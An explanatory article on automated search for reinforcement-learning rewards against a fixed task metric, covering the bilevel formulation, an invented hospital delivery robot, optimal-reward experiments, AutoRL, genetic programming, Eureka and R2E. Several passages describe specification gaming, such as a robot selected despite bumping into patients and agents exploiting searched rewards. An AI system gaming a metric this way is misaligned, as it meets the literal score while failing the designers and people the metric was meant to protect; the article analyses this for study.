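# Automated search for training rewards against a fixed task metric

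## Two loops: what is searched and what stays fixed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. In most projects, a person writes the rule that sets the reward, and the rule stays fixed while the agent trains. In a smaller group of systems, a second program searches for the rule. It trains an agent on each of many candidate rules and keeps the candidates whose agents score best on a separate measure of success, such as matches won or distance travelled. That measure, the task metric, stays fixed throughout.

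Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized the scheme in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, using biological evolution as their model. An animal acts to satisfy hunger or curiosity, while natural selection depends only on reproductive success, so the animal's rewards need not resemble the measure that shaped them. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, use the scheme to train language models to do household chores in a text simulation and solve mathematics problems.

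### Policy, reward and return

An agent acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation of its environment, and its policy, which today is usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action. The reward is the number the agent gets for that step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, and most algorithms count later rewards for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

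Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected return. The return is averaged in this way because chance affects the environment and often the policy's own choices.

The learner is the algorithm that improves the policy, together with its settings, network and training budget. Different learners can produce quite different policies from the same reward.

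### Why designers train on something other than the metric

Sorg (2011) pointed out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that standard practice uses one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its learning. A measure that is excellent for evaluating the agent can be nearly useless for guiding its learning.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, faced the problem in capture the flag, a team game in which each side tries to carry off the other's flag. In a five-minute match, an agent takes thousands of actions before receiving a single signal, whether its team won or lost. Agents trained on this signal alone learned nothing.

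Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, explain why sparse rewards are hard to learn from. If the reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else, all failed attempts have the same return, even those that nearly succeeded. The agent therefore has to reach the goal by luck before it can learn anything. Once it succeeds, it still has to work out which of its actions mattered. Discounting makes learning harder still, because at γ = 0.99, reaching the goal 1,000 steps from now adds only about 0.00004 to the current discounted return.

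A task measure can be hard to train on even when it changes a little with every step. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) discusses a simulated humanoid that must travel as far as possible. Distance is easy to define and measure, but the humanoid may need a very long time to stumble on any movement that increases it, and some of those movements are unwanted, such as running with flailing arms or rolling along the ground. Engineers usually deal with this by hand. They train on distance, watch the result, add a term for energy spent or for an upright torso, adjust the weights between the terms, and train again.

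Each reward term they add also gives the agent something new to pursue for its own sake. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly and neglect the match. Such behaviour, which raises a reward or a metric without achieving what it was meant to measure, is called an exploit. Automated reward search hands the engineers' cycle of training, watching and adjusting to a program. The one large difference is that the program reads a score instead of watching the agent.

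### The two-level problem

Let r stand for a reward function and L for the learner. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning: the learner trains on r, and a policy L(r) comes out. Let J(π) be the score of a policy π on the task metric. The outer loop looks for

r* = the r in R that maximises J(L(r)),

where R is the set of rewards open to the search. The reward that the outer loop picks is the searched reward. Papers use many names for the two quantities. The task metric also appears as fitness, the objective or the extrinsic return, and the searched reward as a proxy reward, an internal reward or an intrinsic reward.

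Each symbol in the expression requires a choice. The score J is normally an average. Faust and colleagues start from a metric on one whole run, such as the distance a humanoid covered, define J as the metric's expected value, and estimate J from 50 runs of each trained policy. These runs don't have to take place where the agent trained. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in one small set of simulated environments and computes J in another, to favour rewards whose agents cope with unfamiliar conditions. For a similar reason, Cheng and colleagues reserve a fifth of their training problems for scoring.

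L(r) is the policy that the learner produces, which may fall well short of the best policy for r. Like Cheng and colleagues, Usaratniwart and colleagues write the inner problem as an exact maximisation, but in practice they stop after a fixed amount of training. An agent is bounded if limited data, memory, computation or planning keeps it from finding the best policy for its reward. Sorg's version of the formula includes the bounded agent, so the best reward for one agent may be poor for another. L also depends on the seed, the number that fixes the randomness of a training run, and results can differ widely between seeds.

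The set R is always far smaller than the set of all reward functions. Faust and colleagues search over the weights of terms that engineers had already written. Cheng and colleagues let a small language model combine four ready-made checks by arithmetic. For mathematics, one of these checks tests whether the final answer is right. The training reward can also include the metric. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) train the policy on the task's own reward plus a learned reward, and adjust the learned reward only according to how much task reward the policy then earns.

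### An invented example: the delivery robot

The robot and all its numbers are invented. It carries parcels along the corridors of a hospital, and its designer measures success in deliveries per hour. That is J. A delivery takes several minutes and thousands of small steering decisions, so the designer trains the robot on a denser reward:

r = w₁ × progress − w₂ × bumps

Progress is how many metres closer the robot has come to its destination in the current step, and bumps is the number of things it has touched. Each delivery requires 100 metres of progress. After each bump, the robot has to stand still for 45 seconds. The outer loop trains one robot from scratch on each of three weightings, then puts each robot to work for an hour.

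| Robot | w₁ | w₂ | Deliveries per hour (J) | Bumps per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 9 | 40 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 60 | 11 | 0 |

Robot A drives fast but spends half of its hour standing still after collisions. Robot C drives very slowly and hits nothing. Robot B has the highest score, so the outer loop selects its weighting, (1, 5).

The selection has to use the fixed metric J, which puts all the candidates on one scale, because the robots' own returns are not comparable. Without discounting, robot B collects 14 × 100 − 5 × 6 = 1,370 in its hour and robot C collects 1,100, but the two returns are calculated with different weights. If the designer multiplied both of robot C's weights by ten, its return for the same hour of driving would rise to 11,000 without any more parcels being delivered.

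Robot A shows the gap between L(r) and the best policy for r. Its reward has no penalty for bumps, and it earned 900. It would have earned 1,400 under the same reward if it had driven as carefully as robot B, in exactly the same way, but its training ended before it learned to. The bump penalty helped robot B by marking each mistake as it happened.

After this first round, the three families of search would proceed differently. Evolution would keep robot B's reward weights, draw new candidates near them, say with w₂ at 3 and at 8, and train a robot on each. Population-based training, introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), would step in while all three robots were still learning. It would overwrite robot A with a copy of robot B, change the copy's reward weights slightly, and let training continue. A meta-gradient method, such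 as that of Zheng and colleagues, would compute how a tiny change in w₂ alters the robot's next learning update and thereby its score, then shift w₂ in the direction that raises the score.

Evolution and population-based training need only a score from the metric for each agent. Usaratniwart and colleagues chose an evolutionary method for this reason, with cases in mind such as a security firm whose client will report how well an agent did on a copy of its private network but not what happened there. Meta-gradient methods have to differentiate through the learning update, but they can adjust thousands of reward parameters at once, which would be far too slow by trial and error. Population-based training and meta-gradients also change the reward during training, so the finished agent is the product of a sequence of rewards, and training with only the last one might not reproduce it. In the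 capture-the-flag work, the outer loop also altered settings of the learner, but none of these methods changes J.

### Score and fidelity

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants parcels to arrive quickly and nobody to get hurt. Given the table, the designer might well choose robot C and accept three fewer deliveries an hour. The outer loop selects robot B, which is the correct choice under its metric, deliveries per hour. Under that metric, a collision counts only as 45 lost seconds, whether the robot hits a door frame or a patient.

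Fidelity is how closely the trained agent's behaviour matches what the designer wanted. It differs from the score on the task metric, and in this example the two rank robots B and C in opposite orders. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at DeepMind, use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Robot B is a mild case because it delivers the parcels and falls short only on something the designer cared about but left out of the metric.

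Writers on AI safety commonly distinguish what the designer wants from the objective that stands in for it. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* separates the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also has the agent optimise a proxy, because the designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly. A reward search has two proxies instead of one. The task metric J stands in for the designer's intent, and the searched reward stands in for J. The outer loop tests every candidate reward against J but never checks whether J matches the designer's intent.

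Much of the theory sets the first link aside. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences, and uses the example of a self-driving car to show what this leaves out. A designer might penalise crashes and reward arrival, then discover that the car drives on the shoulder because nothing in its goals prohibited it. Where the assumption holds, J is the designer's intent, so a higher score means higher fidelity to that intent.

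There are three views on whether keeping J fixed keeps the agent faithful to the task. The first is that it does, because a reward, however strange it looks, survives only if the agent trained on it performs well on the task. A stricter view admits only rewards that cannot change which policy is best, chiefly those of potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state to the task's own reward. The third view is that the metric is an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, and a search that optimizes it hard enough will find the places where it fails. For example, if deliveries per hour is the wrong thing to measure, neither selecting rewards by that metric nor restricting them to shaping does much to protect a patient in the corridor.

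## The case for searching freely and keeping the metric fixed

Some researchers would let the outer loop choose any reward, as long as the task metric stays fixed. They treat the reward as part of the agent's design, like its memory or learning rate. The idea grew out of computer simulations of evolution, in which a creature's inborn likes and dislikes last only if they help it survive.

### An inherited reward

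David Ackley and Michael Littman published an influential simulation of this kind in 1991, which Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Creatures move around a grid, looking for food and hiding from predators. Each has two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the creature senses into a single number for how good its situation is, using inherited weights that stay the same for life. The action network picks the next move, using weights that are inherited at birth and then changed by learning.

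The evaluation network supplies the reward for that learning:

reward at step t = evaluation at step t − evaluation at step t − 1

If a creature's evaluation network gives 0.3 for open ground and 0.5 for a square beside a plant, moving from open ground to that square earns a reward of 0.2, and the learning rule makes such moves more likely. A creature whose network gives high numbers near predators learns to approach them, and probably dies before it can reproduce. Creatures with enough energy copy their genes, with mutations, so evaluation networks that teach useful behaviour spread. Ackley and Littman used survival and reproduction inside the simulation as the outer loop, without writing a formula for fitness.

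One experiment compared how long populations survived when they both evolved and learned, only learned, or only evolved. Populations that did both lasted longest. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

The original paper gave no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) therefore rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping every trial at 2,000 steps. Populations that both evolved and learned survived for 1,075 steps on average, those that only learned for 1,015, and those that only evolved for 837. Creatures that walked at random lasted 864 steps, so evolution alone did worse than random walking, perhaps because 2,000 steps gave it too little time. The order matches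 the original, but adding evolution to learning increased survival time by only about 6%.

Even that 6% may not come from the reward, because a creature's genes also set the starting weights of its action network. Ackley and Littman found that early in a long run, the genes that made food attractive stayed nearly constant across the population. Later those genes began to vary, while the genes for the starting behaviour settled. By then the creatures approached food from birth and no longer needed a reward to teach them. Ackley and Littman also observed "shielding", in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from natural selection, since an outer loop removes a bad reward only if it lowers the score.

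### The optimal reward

Singh and colleagues separated the reward from inherited behaviour in their 2009 experiments. Every agent began life with almost blank estimates of what its actions were worth, and the outer loop chose its reward. A year later, with Sorg as a fourth author, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defined the optimal reward for a learner L as

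r* = the r in R that maximises E_{e ∼ P} E_{h ∼ (L, r, e)} [F(h)]

Here e is an environment drawn at random from a distribution P, and h is the learner's complete lifetime history in e with the reward r. F(h) is that history's score on the task metric, and each E stands for an average.

The formula scores the agent's whole life, including its mistakes while learning, so a reward that speeds up learning scores higher. Averaging over environments keeps the search from favoring a reward that only encodes where the food is in one of them. A good reward has to capture what the environments have in common, and the agent must learn the rest.

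The 2009 paper tested this in a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms. Food and water were in different corners, which varied between environments. The metric counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry, and each meal prevented hunger for only one step. Drinking did not add to the score, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

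The agent lived for 75,000 steps and learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers defined a candidate. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidates, and this one scored highest:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
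| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward copied from the metric would be the same whether or not the agent was thirsty. The best reward subtracted an extra 0.04 for every step on which a hungry agent was also thirsty. Every candidate that beat the best copy of the metric had a similar thirst penalty. The penalty gives the agent immediate feedback about its lack of water, whereas an agent rewarded only for meals has to learn that a drink many steps earlier made its meal possible.

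The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some candidates rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that their agents kept drinking and ate too little. These agents exploited the searched reward but scored low on the fixed metric. Supporters of a free search rely on the metric to filter out such candidates. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, later used genetic programming to find rewards that scored even higher on the same task.

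In a second experiment, food was hidden in boxes, and the agent had to eat it immediately after opening one. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no agent could score during that half. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one of the boxes had just been opened and −0.05 otherwise. Its agents practised opening the empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when food appeared. Agents given the best copy of the metric only started to learn the value of opening boxes once the food arrived. Here too, some rewards went too far, and their agents kept both boxes open more of the time than the best reward's agents did but neglected to eat.

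Rewards that favour the same behaviour can differ in how well an agent learns it from them. In both experiments, a copy of the metric that gave 0 to a hungry agent did much worse than one that gave a small negative number. The agent's estimates start near zero. A negative reward lowers the estimates for actions the agent has tried, so untried actions look better and the agent explores more.

### Agents that fall short of the best policy

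Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain these gains by the agent's limits. An agent that always finds the best policy for its reward gets the highest possible score by training on the metric, so no other reward can improve on that. A bounded agent falls short of this score, which leaves room for a different reward to help.

In an invented example, an agent starts at the left end of a corridor, ten steps from food at the right end. The metric is how soon it eats, and the run ends when it does. Before each move, the agent adds up the discounted rewards (γ = 0.99) for every sequence of moves up to its planning depth, then takes the first move of the sequence with the highest total. If the sequences tie, it goes left or right at random. A move into the left wall leaves it where it is.

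Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else. If it plans two steps ahead, every sequence of moves is worth 0 until it is two steps from the food, so it wanders for an average of 72 steps before it gets that close, and then needs two more. With an added bonus of 0.1 for each square it enters for the first time, moving right is always worth more than moving left, and the agent walks straight to the food.

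| Planning depth | Average steps to eat, reward for food only | Average steps to eat, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 74 | 10 |
| 5 | 35 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

An agent with a depth of 0 moves at random whatever its reward is, so no reward can help it. An agent with a depth of 10 sees the food from the start, so it doesn't need the bonus. The bonus can even slow an agent down. If the corridor also ran ten squares to the left of the starting point, an agent that planned 30 steps ahead would collect the bonuses on the left first and eat after 30 steps instead of ten.

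Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm, but may need to plan up to eight steps ahead to reach it. The outer loop could combine a reward for eating with a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current square. The searched reward made no difference when the bird planned zero steps ahead, or eight or more. Between these depths it helped greatly, and at some depths it helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

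A bird with unlimited planning depth can still be bounded if it lacks information. In another version of the task, it sees the worm only when it is on the same square. Its model of the world also has no memory, so it predicts food in places where it has eaten before, including those it has just emptied. Singh and colleagues report the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
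|---|---|
| Eating only, as in the metric | 1.09 |
| None (random moves) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

The bird that trained on the metric usually got stuck. The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on actions not taken recently and 0.147 on eating, so it mostly rewarded the bird for continuing to move around. This only partly made up for the bird's lack of memory. In longer runs by Sorg and colleagues, the bird with this reward ate about 65% as many worms as a more capable agent that kept track of the places it had already checked.

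This bird has to keep exploring for as long as it lives. Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping cannot produce a lasting change like this, because its influence fades as the agent learns. They also see little use in guaranteeing that the best policy stays the same if the agent will never find it. In their view, allowing only shaping rewards would exclude the rewards that a bounded agent needs.

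A reward can also steer an agent away from situations it handles badly. In one of the tests by Sorg and colleagues, the shortest route to the food went through a dark room where the agent could not tell its location. An agent trained on the metric kept walking in and out of the room on the same side, and ate 0.014 worms per step. The searched reward penalised places where the agent's predictions had been wrong. An agent trained on that reward took the longer route around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step, almost as much as the best agent that avoided the room. In another grid, where a fan blew the agent off course, training on the same reward, unchanged, gave more than twice the score of training on the metric.

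These worlds are tiny, and the researchers designed most of them to expose a particular weakness. They also chose the components of the reward with that weakness in mind, which left the search only two or three weights to set. The experiments therefore show that useful rewards exist for bounded agents, but provide little evidence about whether a search could find them among millions of possibilities. Sorg later developed a gradient method that improves the reward while the agent is running.

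Improving the learner may also work better than improving its reward, but the evidence is mixed. Sorg and colleagues compared the two on a standard test in which an agent swings a two-part arm until its tip is high enough. Rewarding the height of the tip often helped more than representing the arm's position more finely. The result from the rebuilt Ackley and Littman simulation favors improving the learner. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the creatures' neural networks with lists of soft if-then rules, populations that evolved and learned survived 202 steps longer, more than three times what evolution had added to learning in the original design.

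### Why the selected reward cannot do worse on the metric

A simple guarantee supports this view. Let m be the reward that scores the agent by the metric itself, and let J(L(r)) be the metric score of an agent trained on reward r.

1. The outer loop selects the candidate r* with the highest score, so J(L(r*)) ≥ J(L(r)) for every candidate r.
2. The metric's own reward m is a candidate, so J(L(r*)) ≥ J(L(m)).

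The search can be poor as long as it tries m and keeps the best candidate it has seen. The other candidates can be arbitrarily strange.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that m is among the candidates. Singh and colleagues require this in their definition, but many practical searches leave m out. None of the delivery robot's three candidate rewards gave points for deliveries, so a robot trained directly on deliveries might have beaten robot B.

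The second condition is that the outer loop scores every candidate exactly. In practice, it estimates each score from a limited number of runs. Suppose that m's true score is 100 and another reward's is 98. A few lucky runs could raise the weaker reward's estimate to 101, and the outer loop would select it. This becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows, and later experiments show how often selected rewards score lower when tested again.

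The guarantee also doesn't count the training used in the search. It compares two agents with the same amount of training, but finding the better reward may take thousands of training runs. In the box experiment, one life of 10,000 steps for each of the 54,000 rewards already comes to 540 million steps. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent with enough time, in an environment that doesn't change, could learn the best behaviour from a reward that simply copies the metric. The search makes more sense if the designer can use the reward many times, because a good reward can help new agents in all the environments, while long training only teaches one agent where the boxes are in one of them.

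The proof holds for any J, whether or not J measures what the designer wants. If J is badly chosen, the proof guarantees only that the agent will do at least as well on the wrong measure. This problem doesn't appear in the simulations of evolution, because natural selection, unlike an engineer, has no intentions that survival could fail to measure.

Finding a better reward through search can even lower fidelity. An agent that learns poorly from the metric may never discover the metric's flaws. If a new reward makes the agent much better at raising its score on that metric, it may find an exploit it couldn't reach before, and the outer loop will count that as an improvement.

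## Evolving reward weights and reward code

Singh and colleagues could try thousands of rewards because simulating an agent's lifetime in their grid world took little computation. On harder tasks, training a single agent takes millions of steps and often hours of computing, so the outer loop can test fewer candidates and must choose them carefully. The first searches on such tasks set only a handful of reward weights, while later ones generate the whole reward function.

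### Tuning the weights of an existing reward

AutoRL, the method of Faust and colleagues, starts from the reward that engineers wrote for a benchmark task and searches for new weights on its terms. For a walking humanoid, the reward has four terms:

r = w₁ × speed − w₂ × effort − w₃ × impact + w₄ × survival

Effort measures how hard the joints work, impact measures the force of contacts, and survival is a fixed bonus for every step before the humanoid falls. The search runs as follows:

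1. Draw 100 weightings at random and train one agent on each, using 100 workers (processors that run in parallel).
2. When an agent finishes training, run its policy 50 times and average its scores on the task metric.
3. Add the weighting and its score to a record, and keep the policy if it is the best so far.
4. Use the record to choose a new weighting, and train a new agent on it from scratch.
5. Stop after 1,000 agents at most.

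Faust and colleagues call this search evolutionary, but step 4 involves no breeding or mutation. It uses Gaussian process bandits. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that takes the scores recorded so far and predicts the score of any untried weighting, together with a margin of error. The margin is small close to weightings that the search has tried and large far away from them. "Bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of them has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best and machines that might pay better. A standard rule for this choice is

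next w = the w that maximises μ(w) + β σ(w)

where μ(w) is the predicted score, σ(w) is the margin of error, and β sets how strongly the search favours the unknown.

In the invented delivery robot example, bump penalties of 0, 5 and 60 led to 9, 14 and 11 deliveries an hour. Say the model now predicts 14.1 ± 0.3 for a penalty of 6, and 13 ± 2 for a penalty of 25, which is far from anything tried. With β = 2, adding β times the uncertainty to each prediction gives 14.7 and 17, so the next robot trains with a penalty of 25. If it does badly, the model lowers its predictions for the whole region around 25. A search that bred only from the best robot would more likely have tried a penalty near 5.

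Faust and colleagues tested AutoRL on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In three of them, a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker and a humanoid had to travel as far as possible. In the fourth, Humanoid Standup, a humanoid on the floor had to raise itself as high as it could. They used two learners: soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns repeatedly from stored experience, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from its latest runs. AutoRL tuned the reward and kept the learner's default settings. The main comparison was with hyperparameter tuning, which kept the standard reward and spent the same budget tuning the learner's settings, such as its learning rate.

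With SAC, AutoRL beat hyperparameter tuning on all four tasks. The gains were small on the simpler tasks, but the humanoid travelled almost six times as far, an improvement of 489%. With PPO, AutoRL beat it only on the walker and the humanoid.

The 489% figure may slightly overstate the method's advantage. The standard reward balances distance against effort and impacts, and only AutoRL could shift that balance toward distance, the metric used for scoring. But this can't fully explain the result, because AutoRL again won on all four tasks with SAC when Faust and colleagues repeated the experiment with the standard return itself as the task metric. Reweighting the terms evidently made the standard return easier to learn as well.

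These are the weights that AutoRL selected for the two humanoid tasks, with distance and height as the metrics:

| Term | Humanoid, SAC | Humanoid, PPO | Standup, SAC | Standup, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (or height) | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Effort | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Impact | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Survival | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The terms are in different units, so weights can only be compared along a row. The two learners ended up with very different weights for the same task and metric, as one would expect if the best reward depends on the learner. But some of the differences probably don't matter. In the usual version of Humanoid Standup, every run lasts the same number of steps, so the survival bonus adds the same amount whatever the agent does, and it should make little difference whether its weight is 0.97 or 0.02.

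### Metrics that give partial credit

Using height as the metric for Humanoid Standup mattered a great deal because it measures partial progress. Few agents ever reached the height of about 1.4 metres that counts as standing. Many levelled off at about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise onto one knee. With height as the metric, an agent that sits up scores higher than one that lies flat, and the search can look for more weightings like the one that produced it. A metric that recorded only whether the humanoid stood up would give nearly every agent 0. Hundreds of weightings would then have the same score, and the Gaussian process could not distinguish the promising ones from the useless ones.

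Partial credit helped the search progress, but none of the agents selected for height stood up fully, and the best of them settled into a crouch. The one policy that did stand, which AutoRL had selected for the standard return, kept falling over and getting up again.

An earlier version of AutoRL had nevertheless succeeded with a metric that recorded only success or failure. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a wheeled robot to find its way through buildings with a laser range sensor. In one of their two tasks, a run scored 1 if the robot reached its goal and 0 if it didn't. Faust and colleagues later explained that this was enough because some goals are close by with nothing in the way, so even a poor policy reaches a few of them. The average score over many goals then rises gradually as the policy improves, even though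 each run is all or nothing.

The training reward for this task had six terms: a penalty for each step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles, and arrival. Chiang and colleagues chose the weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. It draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, moves the mean toward the ones that scored best, and stretches the distribution in the directions that have improved the score. They trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, for 5 million steps each. This took 12 days, whereas training them one after another, at about 12 hours per agent, would have taken 500 days.

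In the small simulated office where the agents trained, the selected agent scored 0.90, against 0.54 for an agent with a hand-tuned reward. In three larger buildings that neither had seen, the selected agent succeeded in 89% of runs and the hand-tuned agent in 86.5%. The gap may have narrowed partly because these tests allowed more time per run. The hand-tuned agent took long routes because it twirled, alternating between driving forward and reversing. It also coped worse with sensor noise.

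The second task was to follow a planned path marked by waypoints, and the metric was the share of waypoints reached. Here the gain carried over better to the new buildings, where the selected agent succeeded in 98.7% of runs and the hand-tuned one in 88.3%. The best method without learning succeeded in 80%. On a real robot, the policy completed an 80-metre path without a collision in all three attempts.

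In this second task, the search could change part of the metric. A waypoint counted as reached when the robot came within a certain radius, and the search chose that radius as well as the spacing between waypoints. A wider radius raises the score even if the robot drives no better. Chiang and colleagues say that the agents only learned to follow paths well once the search covered these settings, and they suggest that the search found the precision their noisy robot could achieve. That may be right, but the training scores can't show it. The comparison with other planners and the runs on the real robot are better evidence.

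After choosing a reward, Chiang and colleagues ran a second stage of the search to find the best neural network sizes. They ranked the agents in this stage by their return on the chosen reward, not by the task metric. An agent that earned a higher return by exploiting the reward would therefore have counted as an improvement.

### Searching over formulas

A search over weights can only find rewards built from the terms its designer supplied. For the hunger-and-thirst task, Niekum removed this limit by using genetic programming, in which each candidate is a small program that computes the reward from the agent's situation. The search starts with random programs and trains agents on each. It then makes new programs by copying those whose agents scored well and either altering a piece or swapping in a piece of another high-scoring program. Niekum used PushGP, an existing system whose language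 can express any computable function.

The evolved program that beat the best reward of Singh and colleagues had the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, but could use any numbers, while their reward was limited to numbers from a fixed list. Niekum then added the agent's position as two more inputs. The search fell behind at first, caught up after about ten generations and finished slightly higher. Adding up to four random numbers between 0 and 4 as inputs slowed the search only a little.

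In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) expected such a search to be most useful when agents may face any of a range of environments, when environments change over time, and when agents have short lives. Other researchers have used evolution to search a narrower space, for example by evolving only the potential function of a shaping reward.

Genetic programming edits programs at random. This hardly matters in the grid world, where testing a bad program takes only one quick simulation. A reward for a robotic hand may involve dozens of variables, such as fingertip positions and an object's rotation, and nearly all random edits to it would be useless. Because each candidate takes hours to train, searching this way would take far too long.

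### Eureka

Language models that write code offered a way to make edits that are usually sensible. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in the outer loop. Their system, also called Eureka, works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
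2. Eureka trains one agent on each function that runs without errors, and scores the agent on the task metric.
3. It picks the function with the best score and compiles a "reward reflection", a list of the values that the metric and each term of the reward took at intervals during training.
4. GPT-4 receives the function and the reflection, with some general advice. If a term barely changed during training, for instance, it should rescale, rewrite or drop that term. It then writes 16 revised functions.
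5. After five rounds, Eureka returns the best function from any round.

In an example from Ma, Liang and colleagues, a robotic hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first draft of the reward had a term for rotation and a term for the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip. As printed, the draft added this distance to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away from the object. A revision replaced the distance term with one that grows as the fingers get closer. Later changes added a penalty for spinning the object too fast and gave the three terms weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. AutoRL could have found those weights, but it could not have repaired or added a term.

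The tests covered 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, including 20 tasks for a pair of robotic hands. Ma, Liang and colleagues ran the whole search five times per task, training 400 agents for each task. With a fast simulator, each search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors. They then trained five new agents on the final reward and compared them with agents trained on rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

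They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks. The detailed results put it a little lower. Eureka did as well as the human reward or better on all 9 of the general tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, and these 24 tasks out of 29 are the 83%, ties included. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale that measures each reward by

(score − score when trained on the metric) / |human score − score when trained on the metric|

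On this scale, training directly on the metric scores 0 and the human reward scores 1. Ma, Liang and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging so that a few extreme results wouldn't dominate.

Eureka had an advantage in this comparison because it could pick the best of hundreds of rewards, while the human experts had one each. But the learner's settings, which Eureka had to use unchanged, had been chosen to suit the human rewards.

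Further experiments tested the parts of the loop. When GPT-4 was given only the metric's values, without the reward reflection, the average score on the general tasks fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 functions at once gave worse results than writing 16 and then revising the best into 16 more. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but the resulting rewards still matched or beat the human ones on most of the general tasks.

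Ma, Liang and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the best rewards and the human ones, and the correlations were weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, and Eureka's agent still did much better on the metric.

### Searches since Eureka

By late 2026, Eureka had become the standard baseline. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that each round of Eureka revises only the best reward function from the previous round, so one bad round can lose a good line of development. Their system keeps the five best rewards found so far and uses a language model in three roles. As an "Explorer", the model proposes unfamiliar terms. As a "Guardian", it makes cautious repairs to the best reward so far, such as rescaling a term that is too large. As an "Evolver", it combines two good rewards. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second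 round and none in the last.

Chang and colleagues tested R2E on 14 of the kinds of task that Eureka had used. They reran the older methods with the same language model, Qwen3-Max, and the same budget. The scores on four of the tasks were:

| Task | Success signal only | Human reward | Eureka | R2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running speed) | 1.00 | 6.33 | 6.59 | 7.26 |
| Four-fingered hand (successful turns in a row) | 0.06 | 11.37 | 19.24 | 23.45 |
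| Five-fingered hand (successful turns in a row) | 0.05 | 6.94 | 4.93 | 8.96 |
| Arm opening a cabinet (success rate) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

On six single-robot tasks, R2E averaged 2.49 times the human level, compared with 1.46 for Eureka and 2.15 for RF-Agent, which organises the language model's attempts as a tree search. Most of R2E's lead comes from the cabinet task. With the human-written reward, the robot succeeds at it only about 12% of the time, so a perfect success rate is about eight times the human level. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 for R2E, 1.13 for Eureka and 1.26 for RF-Agent. R2E was ahead on all six tasks and on all eight two-handed tasks.

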